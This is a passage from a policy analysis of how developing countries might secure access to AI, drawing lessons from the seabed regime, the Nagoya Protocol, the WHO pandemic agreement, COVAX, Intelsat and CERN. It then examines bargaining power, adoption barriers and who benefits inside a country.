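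A company that wanted to mine had to propose two areas of equal estimated value. The Authority would license one and reserve the other for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, the company had to provide its own on fair commercial terms. The company had to do the same for developing countries mining a reserved area. States kept control of the minerals off their own coasts but gave up the right to claim the deep seabed.

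The United States, Britain and West Germany, whose companies had much of the technology, refused to sign. In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that ended compulsory technology transfer. Developing countries and the Enterprise now have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and if they fail, the Authority can only ask companies and their governments to cooperate. The agreement also cancelled members' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Britain and Germany have since joined, but the United States still has not.

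By 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, but nobody was mining commercially, partly because of high costs and uncertain metal prices, so there was no mining income to share. The reserved areas gave small states something to bargain with. Nauru, a Pacific island country, sponsors a company that holds rights in one of them, but a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, owns it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, and The Metals Company promptly applied for one. Despite the concessions of 1994, the United States had not joined the system and was now bypassing it.

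The AI equivalent would be a treaty that forced Anthropic or Moonshot to hand over its training methods. Frontier states would probably resist it as they resisted Part XI. The seabed case also weakens Cass-Beggs and colleagues' argument that states will keep a promise to redistribute gains if they make it before the gains arrive. States made such a promise in 1982 and rewrote it in 1994, before anyone had earned anything from seabed mining.

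### Paying for genetic resources

The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers plants, microbes and other genetic resources. A country can require foreign researchers to get its consent before collecting samples and to agree on a share of any benefits. Each government writes its own rules, and may choose to have none, so the protocol preserves much domestic control. A country's earnings depend on the contracts it can negotiate.

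By late 2025 governments had issued more than 6,000 certificates recording that users had permission, more than half of them from India. Nobody knows how much users have paid, because many of the contracts are confidential. One of the clearest successes is in South Africa, where the rooibos tea industry agreed in 2019 to pay the Khoi and San peoples for their traditional knowledge, at 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive. The first yearly payment was 12.2 million rand, which was less than $1 million at the time. South Africa had unusual bargaining power because rooibos is not grown commercially anywhere else.

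Countries have much less power over genetic information. Once a laboratory publishes a gene sequence, a company can download it without visiting the country or signing anything. The convention's members responded in 2025 by launching the Cali Fund, which asks large companies that profit from such data to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. Companies don't have to prove where each sequence came from, but contributions are voluntary.

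A country that wants payment for its language data has the same problem. It can negotiate over recordings that only its broadcasters hold, but not over text that AI developers have already copied from the internet.

### The unfinished pandemic system

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, tries to settle how countries will exchange pathogen samples and medical products before an emergency (WHO, 2025). Countries agree to share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data quickly through a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. During a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would make available to the WHO a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as they are produced. It would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need. A factory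 making 100 million vaccine doses a month would offer about 20 million of them, including at least 10 million free.

The second half of the target is less certain than the first. The Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, points out that the second half depends on each manufacturer's "nature and capacity". Manufacturers also have to share technology only "as mutually agreed". According to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), the last dispute was over whether technology transfer should be strictly voluntary or carry stronger obligations. Developing countries again had to accept something close to the seabed compromise of 1994. Every state keeps the right to make its own health laws in return for sharing pathogens.

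None of this is in operation, because governments have not agreed on the annex that contains the PABS rules. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported in November that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 had made progress but produced no deal, and that negotiators planned more rounds for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the World Health Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. Under the agreement, all parts of the system must start together, which prevents manufacturers from getting the pathogens before poorer countries have a claim on the vaccines but also allows one unresolved issue to delay the whole system.

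After the September round, negotiators still disagreed about basic matters, including which pathogens the system should cover and what laboratories and databases should do (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that blocs from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean wanted legal certainty about what manufacturers would owe, and that most of them called for standard binding contracts. The EU opposed such contracts, and its chief negotiator criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

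Even a binding contract might give countries less power than they expect. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that withholding pathogens is unreliable leverage because manufacturers can often get them elsewhere, and it may be impractical to trace which sample led to which vaccine. Love would impose the obligation when a company seeks approval to sell its product, since governments control that step.

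This idea suits AI well. A government cannot take back text a developer has already used for training, but it can require developers that sell to its hospitals to provide continued service or a local backup. Like the shut-off right that Mottley wants, this requirement would work best if many buyers imposed it together.

### COVAX and the export bans

Gavi, the WHO and other partners ran COVAX to jointly buy Covid-19 vaccines for countries at every income level. It resembles proposals to pool purchases of AI services. Each government decided which vaccines to approve and whom to vaccinate first, while COVAX negotiated with manufacturers and divided the doses.

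COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, so it reached less than half the target on time. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories and saved many lives. But vaccines that arrive two years late are less useful, because many people have already caught the disease or found another supplier.

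Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers early and took much of the first supply. COVAX also depended heavily on one company, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections surged at home, the Indian government restricted vaccine exports. In mid-May UNICEF, which handled deliveries, said COVAX was about to ship its 65 millionth dose when it should have shipped at least 170 million. The Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November.

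India was facing one of the worst outbreaks of the pandemic, and few governments would have exported vaccines in its position. Italy was in a much less desperate position when it blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia. COVAX's contracts could not override such orders, just as Legion's contract with Anthropic could not keep Fable 5 running. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that having lost access to vaccines still worried developing countries when they negotiated the pandemic agreement.

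The agreement does little to prevent export bans. Governments recognise the importance of keeping emergency trade measures "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary", but they don't promise to avoid them. India could have argued that its restrictions met all four tests. The wording would still be a reasonable starting point for an AI continuity clause if the clause also set a time limit and protected named services. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have failed at least the "targeted" test, since it covered every foreign national.

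### Intelsat's shared satellites

Intelsat is the closest precedent for a jointly owned AI service. Eleven countries founded it in 1964 to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, each member invested in proportion to its use of the system. A country with 2 per cent of the use would provide about 2 per cent of the capital, have 2 per cent of the votes on the board, and earn a return from user fees.

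The American company Comsat began with 61 per cent of the shares in Intelsat, but its stake fell as other countries used the system more. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the board's votes. Small members could combine their shares to get a seat, and a separate assembly gave every government one vote. Countries that had not joined could still buy service at the same rates as members. Governments kept control over their domestic telephone networks and could run their own domestic satellites, but had to consult Intelsat before starting an international system that might take customers from it.

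Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, and by 2001 it had more than 140 members and served about 200 countries and territories. It gave poorer countries international telephone and television links they could not have afforded alone. Members then turned it into a private company, under pressure from the United States and from competitors with their own satellites and cables. They kept a small intergovernmental body to make sure the company continued to serve poor and remote countries.

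The United States kept its power over satellite technology despite shared ownership. In the 1970s France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellites, and Washington agreed only on condition that the satellites did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. Members of a joint AI project that relied on American chips could face similar conditions, and few of them could afford to develop their own chips.

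Voting by use is worth copying for a computing pool. A country would gain influence as its hospitals and universities used more of the machines, without a dispute over the value of its earlier contributions. But a country with few engineers would begin with few votes and might never gain many. Intelsat partly made up for this weakness with open access and equal votes in its assembly.

### CERN and SESAME

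CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states, which contribute roughly in proportion to national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the total, but each member has one vote in the governing council. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them "generally available". Members keep their own research programmes and universities, but no member can decide alone what the shared machines will study.

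The arrangement at CERN has lasted since 1954. Physicists there discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, and CERN put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain in 1993, so countries that had never paid anything also benefited. But CERN limits who can take part. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its council decided to end cooperation with Russia, and that cooperation ended in November 2024.

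SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan that uses intense light to study materials, applied a similar model in a poorer and more divided region. Its members include Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority. Scientists proposed it in the late 1990s, Germany donated parts of an old machine, and the laboratory opened in 2017. Money was a constant problem. International sanctions made it hard for Iran to pay its share, and electricity was so expensive that Jordan used EU aid to build a solar plant for the laboratory.

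The SESAME light source shows that governments without diplomatic relations can share a machine on one member's territory. But it took about twenty years and a lot of outside help, which is a warning to anyone planning a regional computing centre. A light source can still do useful science if it opens several years late, but AI chips bought at the start of such a delay would be obsolete by the time the centre opened.

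### Why some regimes delivered more

| Regime | Promise | Who had to deliver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA technical cooperation | Help with peaceful nuclear uses | Governments, through the IAEA | 92 to 99 per cent of the yearly target paid, 2015–2024 |
| Fuel bank | Emergency reactor fuel | The IAEA, from its own stock | Stocked since 2019; no reported requests |
| Seabed convention | Technology and mining income | Mining companies | Transfer duty removed in 1994; no mining income by 2025 |
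| Nagoya Protocol | A share of benefits from genetic resources | Users, under individual contracts | Some payments; total unknown |
| Pandemic agreement | A target of 20 per cent of emergency products | Manufacturers | Not in operation |
| COVAX | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | Manufacturers, if their governments allowed exports | Less than half on time; nearly all by the end of 2023 |
| Intelsat | Worldwide satellite links | An organisation that members owned | Global coverage from 1969 |
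| CERN | A shared laboratory and open results | An organisation that members owned | In operation since 1954 |

The regimes with the best records mostly owned what they had promised to share, or collected modest sums from governments. Those that relied on private companies to deliver did worse, especially where a company's own government could block delivery. This is a reason to prefer jointly owned computing centres and stored copies of open models to promises of future access to a company's best system.

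Ownership is probably only part of the explanation. CERN shares knowledge that has few immediate military or commercial uses, so its members lose little by publishing it. COVAX had the much harder task of distributing vaccines during an emergency, when every government wanted them at once. If CERN had tried to distribute the first Covid vaccines, it would have faced the same export bans.

Self-interest also helped. Intelsat's members earned a return and got better telephone service, and the states that pay most for the IAEA's assistance want its inspections to continue. Rich countries had less to lose if COVAX delivered late, because they had already secured doses elsewhere. A frontier state that depended on a shared AI facility for some of its own work would have a stronger reason to keep it running than one that only donated to it.

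### Where the comparisons with AI fail

**Private ownership.** Wiaterek and Snoeij list the dominance of private companies as one of the main obstacles to sharing AI, because those companies expect low profits and regulatory risks in much of the Global Majority. CERN had no commercial competitors. When Intelsat began, Congress had already made Comsat the only American company in international satellite communications, so the US government could negotiate through one firm. Several American companies now sell frontier models, and each wants to keep its methods secret from the others and from foreigners. A public project could buy their services or compete with them, but it could not take over the field as Intelsat did. Intelsat itself stopped being a public body after private competitors became able to offer the same service.

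The IAEA took nine years after its board's decision to fill its fuel bank, and negotiators have already spent well over a year on the PABS annex. If an AI agreement took as long and promised a particular model, it would guarantee access to an outdated one. The 20 per cent rule suggests a better approach because it applies to whatever a manufacturer is making at the time. An AI agreement could promise a model no more than six months behind the supplier's best public one, or a fixed share of the supplier's current computing capacity.

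Dennis and colleagues observe that software usually spreads more easily than physical technology. This makes AI easier to share than vaccines in one respect, because giving Kenya a copy of a model doesn't leave fewer for Ghana. COVAX's hardest task was dividing a limited supply, and with AI that problem would arise only for the chips that run the model.

But AI models can be copied, which undermines the inspections the nuclear bargain depends on. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, and a supplier can demand its return. A state that copied a model's weights could still show inspectors the original, or return it to the supplier and keep the copy. Ho and colleagues cite the fuel bank and Gavi as models for an institution that would spread access to frontier AI, but they acknowledge that the technology's dual uses could limit what the institution could safely distribute.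 Chips fit the nuclear comparison better, since inspectors can at least count them.

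## What decides how Global Majority countries fare

The same agreement can be worth far more to one country than to another. Rooibos earned money for South Africans under the Nagoya Protocol, while a country with the same legal rights but more common plants may have earned nothing. AI agreements will probably have equally uneven results, since Global Majority countries differ in what they can offer a supplier and in how well they can use what they get.

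### Four kinds of country

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort these countries by capability and by what their governments want from AI policy. Capability covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. Cai and Guan grade it low, medium or medium-high. They leave out a "high" grade because virtually no country in the group approaches the United States or China across the whole range. The result is four types:

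- **Sovereignty-shaping** countries, such as India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have enough money, customers or diplomatic weight to write rules of their own.
- **Rule-balancing** countries, mostly in South-East Asia, agree on voluntary regional guidelines so that they don't have to choose between American, European and Chinese rules.
- **Development-first** countries, including most of Africa, treat AI mainly as a tool for farming, health care and schools.
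- **External-embedding** countries, such as the Pacific and Caribbean islands, mostly adopt rules that others have written.

These types describe countries' strategies better than their capability. Uruguay falls in the last and supposedly weakest group, yet it ranks 55th in the government AI readiness index that Cai and Guan use, and 92 per cent of its people are online. Kenya ranks 68th, with 35 per cent online. Egypt belongs to the strongest group but has only 13 data centres, fewer than Kenya.

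Cai and Guan are more persuasive on why a government's capability affects its choices. A country with experienced regulators can borrow data protection law from Europe and industrial policy from China and adapt both, while a country without them tends to copy one foreign template whole. Cai and Guan also expect countries to form loose coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable compute, open models and data in local languages. They doubt that such different countries will soon act as a bloc.

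### India, the Emirates, Kenya and Rwanda

Cai and Guan give the rank, share of people online and number of data centres for each country below. The last column is the country's population divided by its number of data centres.

| Country | AI readiness rank | People online | Data centres | People per data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 100% | 57 | 200,000 |
| India | 27 | 65% | 296 | 5 million |
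| Kenya | 68 | 35% | 19 | 3 million |
| Nigeria | 70 | 41% | 28 | 8 million |
| Rwanda | 74 | 32% | 3 | 5 million |

India has about as many people per data centre as Rwanda. The comparison is crude, because it counts a small server room the same as a huge campus, but it suggests that India's strength in negotiations comes from its total size rather than from having more computing power per person.

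**India** has a very large market, a software industry and a national AI programme with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. In February 2026, G42, a technology company owned by the Emirati state, agreed to build a supercomputer in India with the American chip firm Cerebras and an Emirati university. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, explains that Emirati money will pay for the machine and its chips are American, but Indian rules will govern it and its data must stay in India. Its planned speed of 8 exaflops would equal roughly 8,000 H100s, or about a fifth of India's public pool of GPUs, if both figures use the same numerical precision. India also decides who may use its public GPUs and at what price, but it still can't make the most advanced chips.

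**The Emirates** have capital, energy and a government that can decide quickly. They obtained American compute on condition that they limit their work with China. At home they can use AI for almost anything, and Cai and Guan report that 54 per cent of people there use generative AI. They also choose where to invest abroad, as the Indian deal shows. Their weakness is that they still rely on American chips.

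Kenya has M-Pesa, a mobile payment system that much of the country uses, and a reputation as a regional centre for new technology. It writes its own AI strategy and can set conditions on its language data. So far it has gained a seat in the testing network and a vote in WAICO, but neither membership entitles it to chips or a model. Nigeria has about four times as many people and its own language model, N-ATLAS. Unreliable electricity holds the country back, and building a data centre there can cost up to $15 million per megawatt.

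**Rwanda**, a low-income country of about 14 million people, has little to sell and few customers for AI. Its main asset is a government that donors consider capable. In 2023 it became the first African country to adopt a national AI policy. It later signed a $7.5 million agreement with the Gates Foundation to expand AI in health care, farming and education, which is about as much as each vulnerable country would receive in a year from the illustrative 1 per cent levy on Anthropic. Rwanda can still decide where to try a new tool and when to stop. But a donor can decline to renew a grant, and with only three data centres, Rwanda will have to run many of its models abroad.

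Nothing in the published terms of these arrangements guarantees that a frontier model will stay available.

### What gives a country bargaining power

An asset gives a state bargaining power if the state can withhold it without seriously harming itself and the other side can't easily get it elsewhere, but few assets meet both conditions for long.

A large market gives a government the most bargaining power when customers pay and the government could plausibly keep a supplier out. India meets the first condition only partly, because many of its users pay little or nothing. Suppliers still want these users, who may pay later and would otherwise go to a competitor. A small country could gain some of this bargaining power by buying jointly with its neighbours, provided none of them accepts a separate offer first.

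Minerals give developing countries less bargaining power than they appear to. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) shows that these countries produce several minerals essential to AI hardware but depend on a few large economies to buy their exports, so a government that stops shipments may run out of money before chip makers face a shortage. Minerals alone also don't appear to explain membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, whose signatories share strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States.

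Energy helps a country that can also offer capital and a reliable grid, as the Emirates can. In the World Bank's trade model, cheap power alone attracts few customers. Once a company has built a data centre, the host country can ask for more, because the company can no longer take the project elsewhere. The supplier regains the advantage as the chips age and need replacing.

Data is worth most before anyone has copied it. African Voices, a project for languages with little digital material, has assembled more than 500 speech datasets. If a country publishes such recordings freely, foreign developers may improve their models in its languages at no cost to the country, but it can no longer sell the recordings. If it charges, developers may leave the language out. Publishing is probably the better choice for a language with few speakers who would pay for AI products, because developers lose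 little by leaving it out.

Votes count where a majority can decide and the supplier doesn't have to agree, as with the appointment of the UN's scientific panel.

### Could India win terms for others?

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggested in April 2025 that India might use its market to secure better terms for the wider Global Majority. They described India as the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market, and raised as a research question whether it could demand access to frontier AI systems along with the means to develop such systems locally. The AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 was an early test of this idea.

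Two months before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) asked India to include a clause in the declaration committing signatories to open-weight models, culturally representative datasets and responsible licensing. The final declaration supported open-source AI only in general, voluntary terms. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits the summit with showing that developing countries' needs could be central to the global agenda. That is a real achievement, but the summit gave no other country a right to a model or a chip. India's own deal for a supercomputer, signed alongside the summit, was much more concrete.

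The summit's result is what one would expect, though one summit can't settle the matter. If India threatens to restrict its market, it bears the consequences and will want the reward. If it also asked a supplier to serve Malawi, it would have to accept less for itself or hold out longer. India's decision in 2021 to keep scarce vaccines at home also suggests that it would put its own needs first.

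India could still negotiate benefits for other countries when the supplier can extend them at little cost. Once a company has written a continuity clause for India, for example, it could offer Nepal the same wording at little extra expense. India could publish the contract and ask the company to offer those terms to any low-income country, much as trade agreements often extend a concession made to one country to the others. This would work for contract terms, technical standards and software, but it would work badly for chips, because India would have to give up each chip that went to Nepal.

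### Electricity, connections and people

A country gains little from good terms if it can't put AI to work. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026) reported that sub-Saharan Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, and that some 900 million people there were offline. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (April 2026) put low-income countries' share of ChatGPT use at less than 1 per cent, though roughly one person in twelve lives in those countries.

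The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose a health ministry receives a free model for its 1,000 clinics. If 60 per cent of the clinics have reliable electricity, half of those have a usable internet connection, and 40 per cent of those have trained staff, only 120 clinics can use the model. A better model would not help the other 880. If the other proportions stayed the same, reliable electricity everywhere would raise the number of clinics able to use the model to 200, while doubling the share with trained staff instead would raise it to 240.

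Clever design can get around some of these problems. Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* describes an AI service that teachers in Sierra Leone use through WhatsApp. An answer takes less than one kilobyte of data, while an ordinary web search takes about 2.5 megabytes, so teachers can get thousands of answers for the price of one search. They still need a charged phone. Such services can spread quickly in poor countries, but they do little to increase a state's control if the model runs on a foreign server.

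In the World Bank's report, governments cite skills and connectivity as the main problems in front-line services and data as the main problem in back offices, while businesses mostly lack information and finance. *Closing the Adoption Gap*, by Kapur and Rosenberg for the think tank New America, uses interviews, surveys and case studies to examine why AI does so much less in the Global South than it could. It finds that people there have to deploy AI amid scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions, and it emphasises fitting AI into the work people already do. The Atlantic Council likewise argues that turning a promising demonstration into a lasting system takes training, usable data, evaluation, procurement and a plan for when something goes wrong, rather than more technology.

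A government's procurement largely determines whether it loses control when it adopts AI. A ministry that can't judge competing offers may accept free software from a donor, then discover three years later that its patient records work with no other system. Cai and Guan warn that cloud companies and aid agencies can build their own data standards and purchasing requirements into the help they give, and recommend that every cooperation agreement include clauses against lock-in. The advice comes from a Chinese university, which makes it a useful standard for judging Chinese offers as well as American ones.

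The buyer also needs to know whether the product works. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, so a ministry will often have to run its own trial. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that spending on safety helps adoption. This is plausible because doctors, for example, are more willing to use a tool that somebody has tested locally. Cai and Guan worry that strict European-style rules could stifle small developers if a poor country adopts them too early. A government could address both concerns by first testing what it buys for its own hospitals and schools, and leaving most private uses alone until it has more inspectors.

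### Whether to build or buy

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that governments with high public debt have little room for expensive AI industrial policies and often measure the full cost poorly. They can still improve governance and create conditions for businesses to use AI productively.

The argument about cost is hard to rebut. Ghana, which defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022, plans a national AI development centre costing $250 million. Anthropic spends about that much on computing every two or three days. The centre can't make Ghana competitive at the frontier, but there may be other good reasons to build it, such as keeping Ghanaian researchers at home.

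The opposing case is that a country that only buys AI will become steadily more dependent on the sellers. CSIS's *An Open Door* reports fear among developing countries of a new cycle of digital colonialism if they cannot adapt models or build new ones. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could happen. Many poorer countries earn foreign currency from cheap labour, in factories or in work such as telemarketing. If AI can do that work, companies may move it back to their own countries and automate it. The poorer countries would then need to buy more AI with less money, and their weaker economies would further reduce their bargaining power.

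In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) starts from a similar fear, that if robots and other AI-enhanced machines produce most future growth, their owners will receive most of the income. Proenca therefore recommends that governments help local firms acquire these machines rather than buy shares in frontier AI companies. A country that followed this advice would adopt foreign technology on a large scale, but its own firms would own the machines.

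Employment figures don't yet show the losses that Abungu and colleagues predicted. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced jobs much more in high-income countries than in poorer ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. However, this is partly because those countries use AI so little. The findings are also a poor guide to what will happen when AI agents can do an outsourced job from start to finish.

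Adapting an existing model is an option between building and buying. The World Bank recommends it to nearly all developing countries, and it costs far less than building from scratch. Nigeria adapted an American model to make N-ATLAS. This option may become less available, since the Bank also finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

The two sides would disagree less if they asked what a country would have left if its supplier withdrew. Buying subscriptions and training engineers both count as adoption, but only training engineers makes it easier to change suppliers.

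### What Oxford researchers recommend

Adan and colleagues built readiness into the benefit-sharing framework they published in December 2025. Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. The framework also outlines what Global Majority states need before they can benefit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's recommendations to India, which came out of a workshop linked to the same work, show what this would involve:

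- a shared public supply of datasets, models and APIs, with India's public supercomputers as a possible first hub;
- a review, led by Global Majority researchers, of where AI already in use helps people and where it harms them;
- licences and patent pools that make protected technology easier to use, with safeguards for traditional knowledge;
- coalitions of countries that share a need, such as a stronger electricity grid, whether they are rich or poor.

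The review would be the cheapest of these and could help with the others. If a diagnostic tool had failed in Lagos, a ministry in Kigali could find out before buying it. The shared supply of models and data would do more for domestic control, because countries could adapt what they took from it, but somebody would have to pay for its upkeep.

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. A government can begin the first three without permission from the United States or China, and the fourth requires only its neighbours' cooperation. These priorities are sensible because they stay useful whichever AI model turns out to be best. They are also slow, so they would do little for a hospital that lost access to its AI model next month.

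For matters that need a frontier state's consent, the paper proposes three approaches. Interest alignment means finding terms that benefit both sides. Participatory architecture gives Global Majority countries a role in the institutions that govern AI. Safety assurance addresses frontier states' fear that wider access will spread dangerous capabilities. A country like Rwanda might find safety assurance the easiest to offer, because a well-run government can promise secure data centres and honest inspections even without minerals or a large market.

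### Learning from other developing countries

Countries with similar problems can also help each other. Sharma and Munga found that earlier projects among developing countries, known as South–South cooperation, had uneven results. From the 1970s, Brazil's agricultural research agency, EMBRAPA, taught African partners methods that had turned the Cerrado, a Brazilian savannah, into farmland. Yields improved in some places, but the methods also contributed to soil damage and water shortages. The Brazilian methods needed local experts to correct them, as American ones would have, and farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that used less water.

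India's Pan-African e-Network connected African institutions to Indian universities and hospitals for teaching and telemedicine. It strengthened technical ties, but its top-down structure caused delays and left participants unsure who was responsible for what. Sharma and Munga expect such problems to matter more in AI because the technology changes quickly and needs constant adjustment.

They also doubt that many countries could copy India's GPU pool. India has a large budget, many engineers and bargaining power with suppliers, but other countries can borrow its division of roles between private owners and a government that pays for access. South Africa offers a different model in its publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing, which also serves researchers in neighbouring countries. Those countries get computing time without building a centre, although South Africa presumably decides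 what happens when demand exceeds supply.

Data may be easier to share. More than thirty institutions across Latin America and the Caribbean have contributed over 8 terabytes of text to LatAm-GPT, a language model coordinated by Chile's national AI centre. They generally keep ownership of their data and license it for defined uses, such as training, so a national library can help build the model without giving its collection away. Nobody yet knows whether people will prefer the model to a commercial one, but the licences could be useful even if the model fails.

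Sharma and Munga recommend linking new cooperation to programmes that already work, such as India's, and creating places where officials and engineers from different countries can test systems together over several years. EMBRAPA's experience supports this, because the best methods in Mozambique and Zambia came from people who kept working on the problem after the first version disappointed them.

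### Who gains inside a country

A state may use the power it gains from AI sovereignty against its own people. New America's *Re-Coding Agency* (2025) argues that national AI policies can enrich political and business elites while exposing citizens to surveillance and economic disruption. Most of the taxpayer money spent on a national computing centre may go to Nvidia or Huawei. Even India's digital public infrastructure, which other countries admire for bringing people into the banking system, could strengthen state surveillance.

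Abungu and colleagues fear that highly capable AI could make repressive governments last longer, especially where courts and parliaments are weak. Governments have so far needed thousands of people to read everyone's messages, and some of those people might refuse or talk to a journalist. Using an AI model to read the messages avoids both risks.

This makes some arrangements for domestic control less attractive. A supplier can cut off police who use its API to spy on dissidents, but it can't stop police who run an open-weight model on the state's own machines. Running a model this way means a decision in Washington can't cut off a hospital, but it can't cut off a secret police force either. Still, foreign suppliers can't be relied on to protect people's rights, because they also want to keep governments as customers. Independent courts and a free press at home protect citizens better.

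Even a well-meaning government may distribute the benefits badly. People without a phone or a connection get nothing from a chatbot that replaces a local office. The World Bank examined an attempt in Bangladesh to use mobile phone data to identify poor people for assistance, and judged the method "not yet a solution". Large firms are also further ahead than small ones in adopting AI, particularly for more complex uses.

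Some governments have tried to get a return for the public. According to Sharma and Munga, India takes a stake of about 2 to 4 per cent in start-ups that use its subsidised computing power. If one became worth $1 billion, the public share could be worth $20 million to $40 million. Whether that money reached poor Indians would depend on India's own budget debate, which no international agreement can decide.

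Donors and frontier states could attach human rights conditions to the access they give, but many recipients would call this interference, and a supplier could use the conditions selectively against governments it disliked. Requiring governments to publish their AI contracts would intrude less, because they would still make each decision themselves. Local journalists and opposition parties could then see what the state had bought, from whom and for what purpose.
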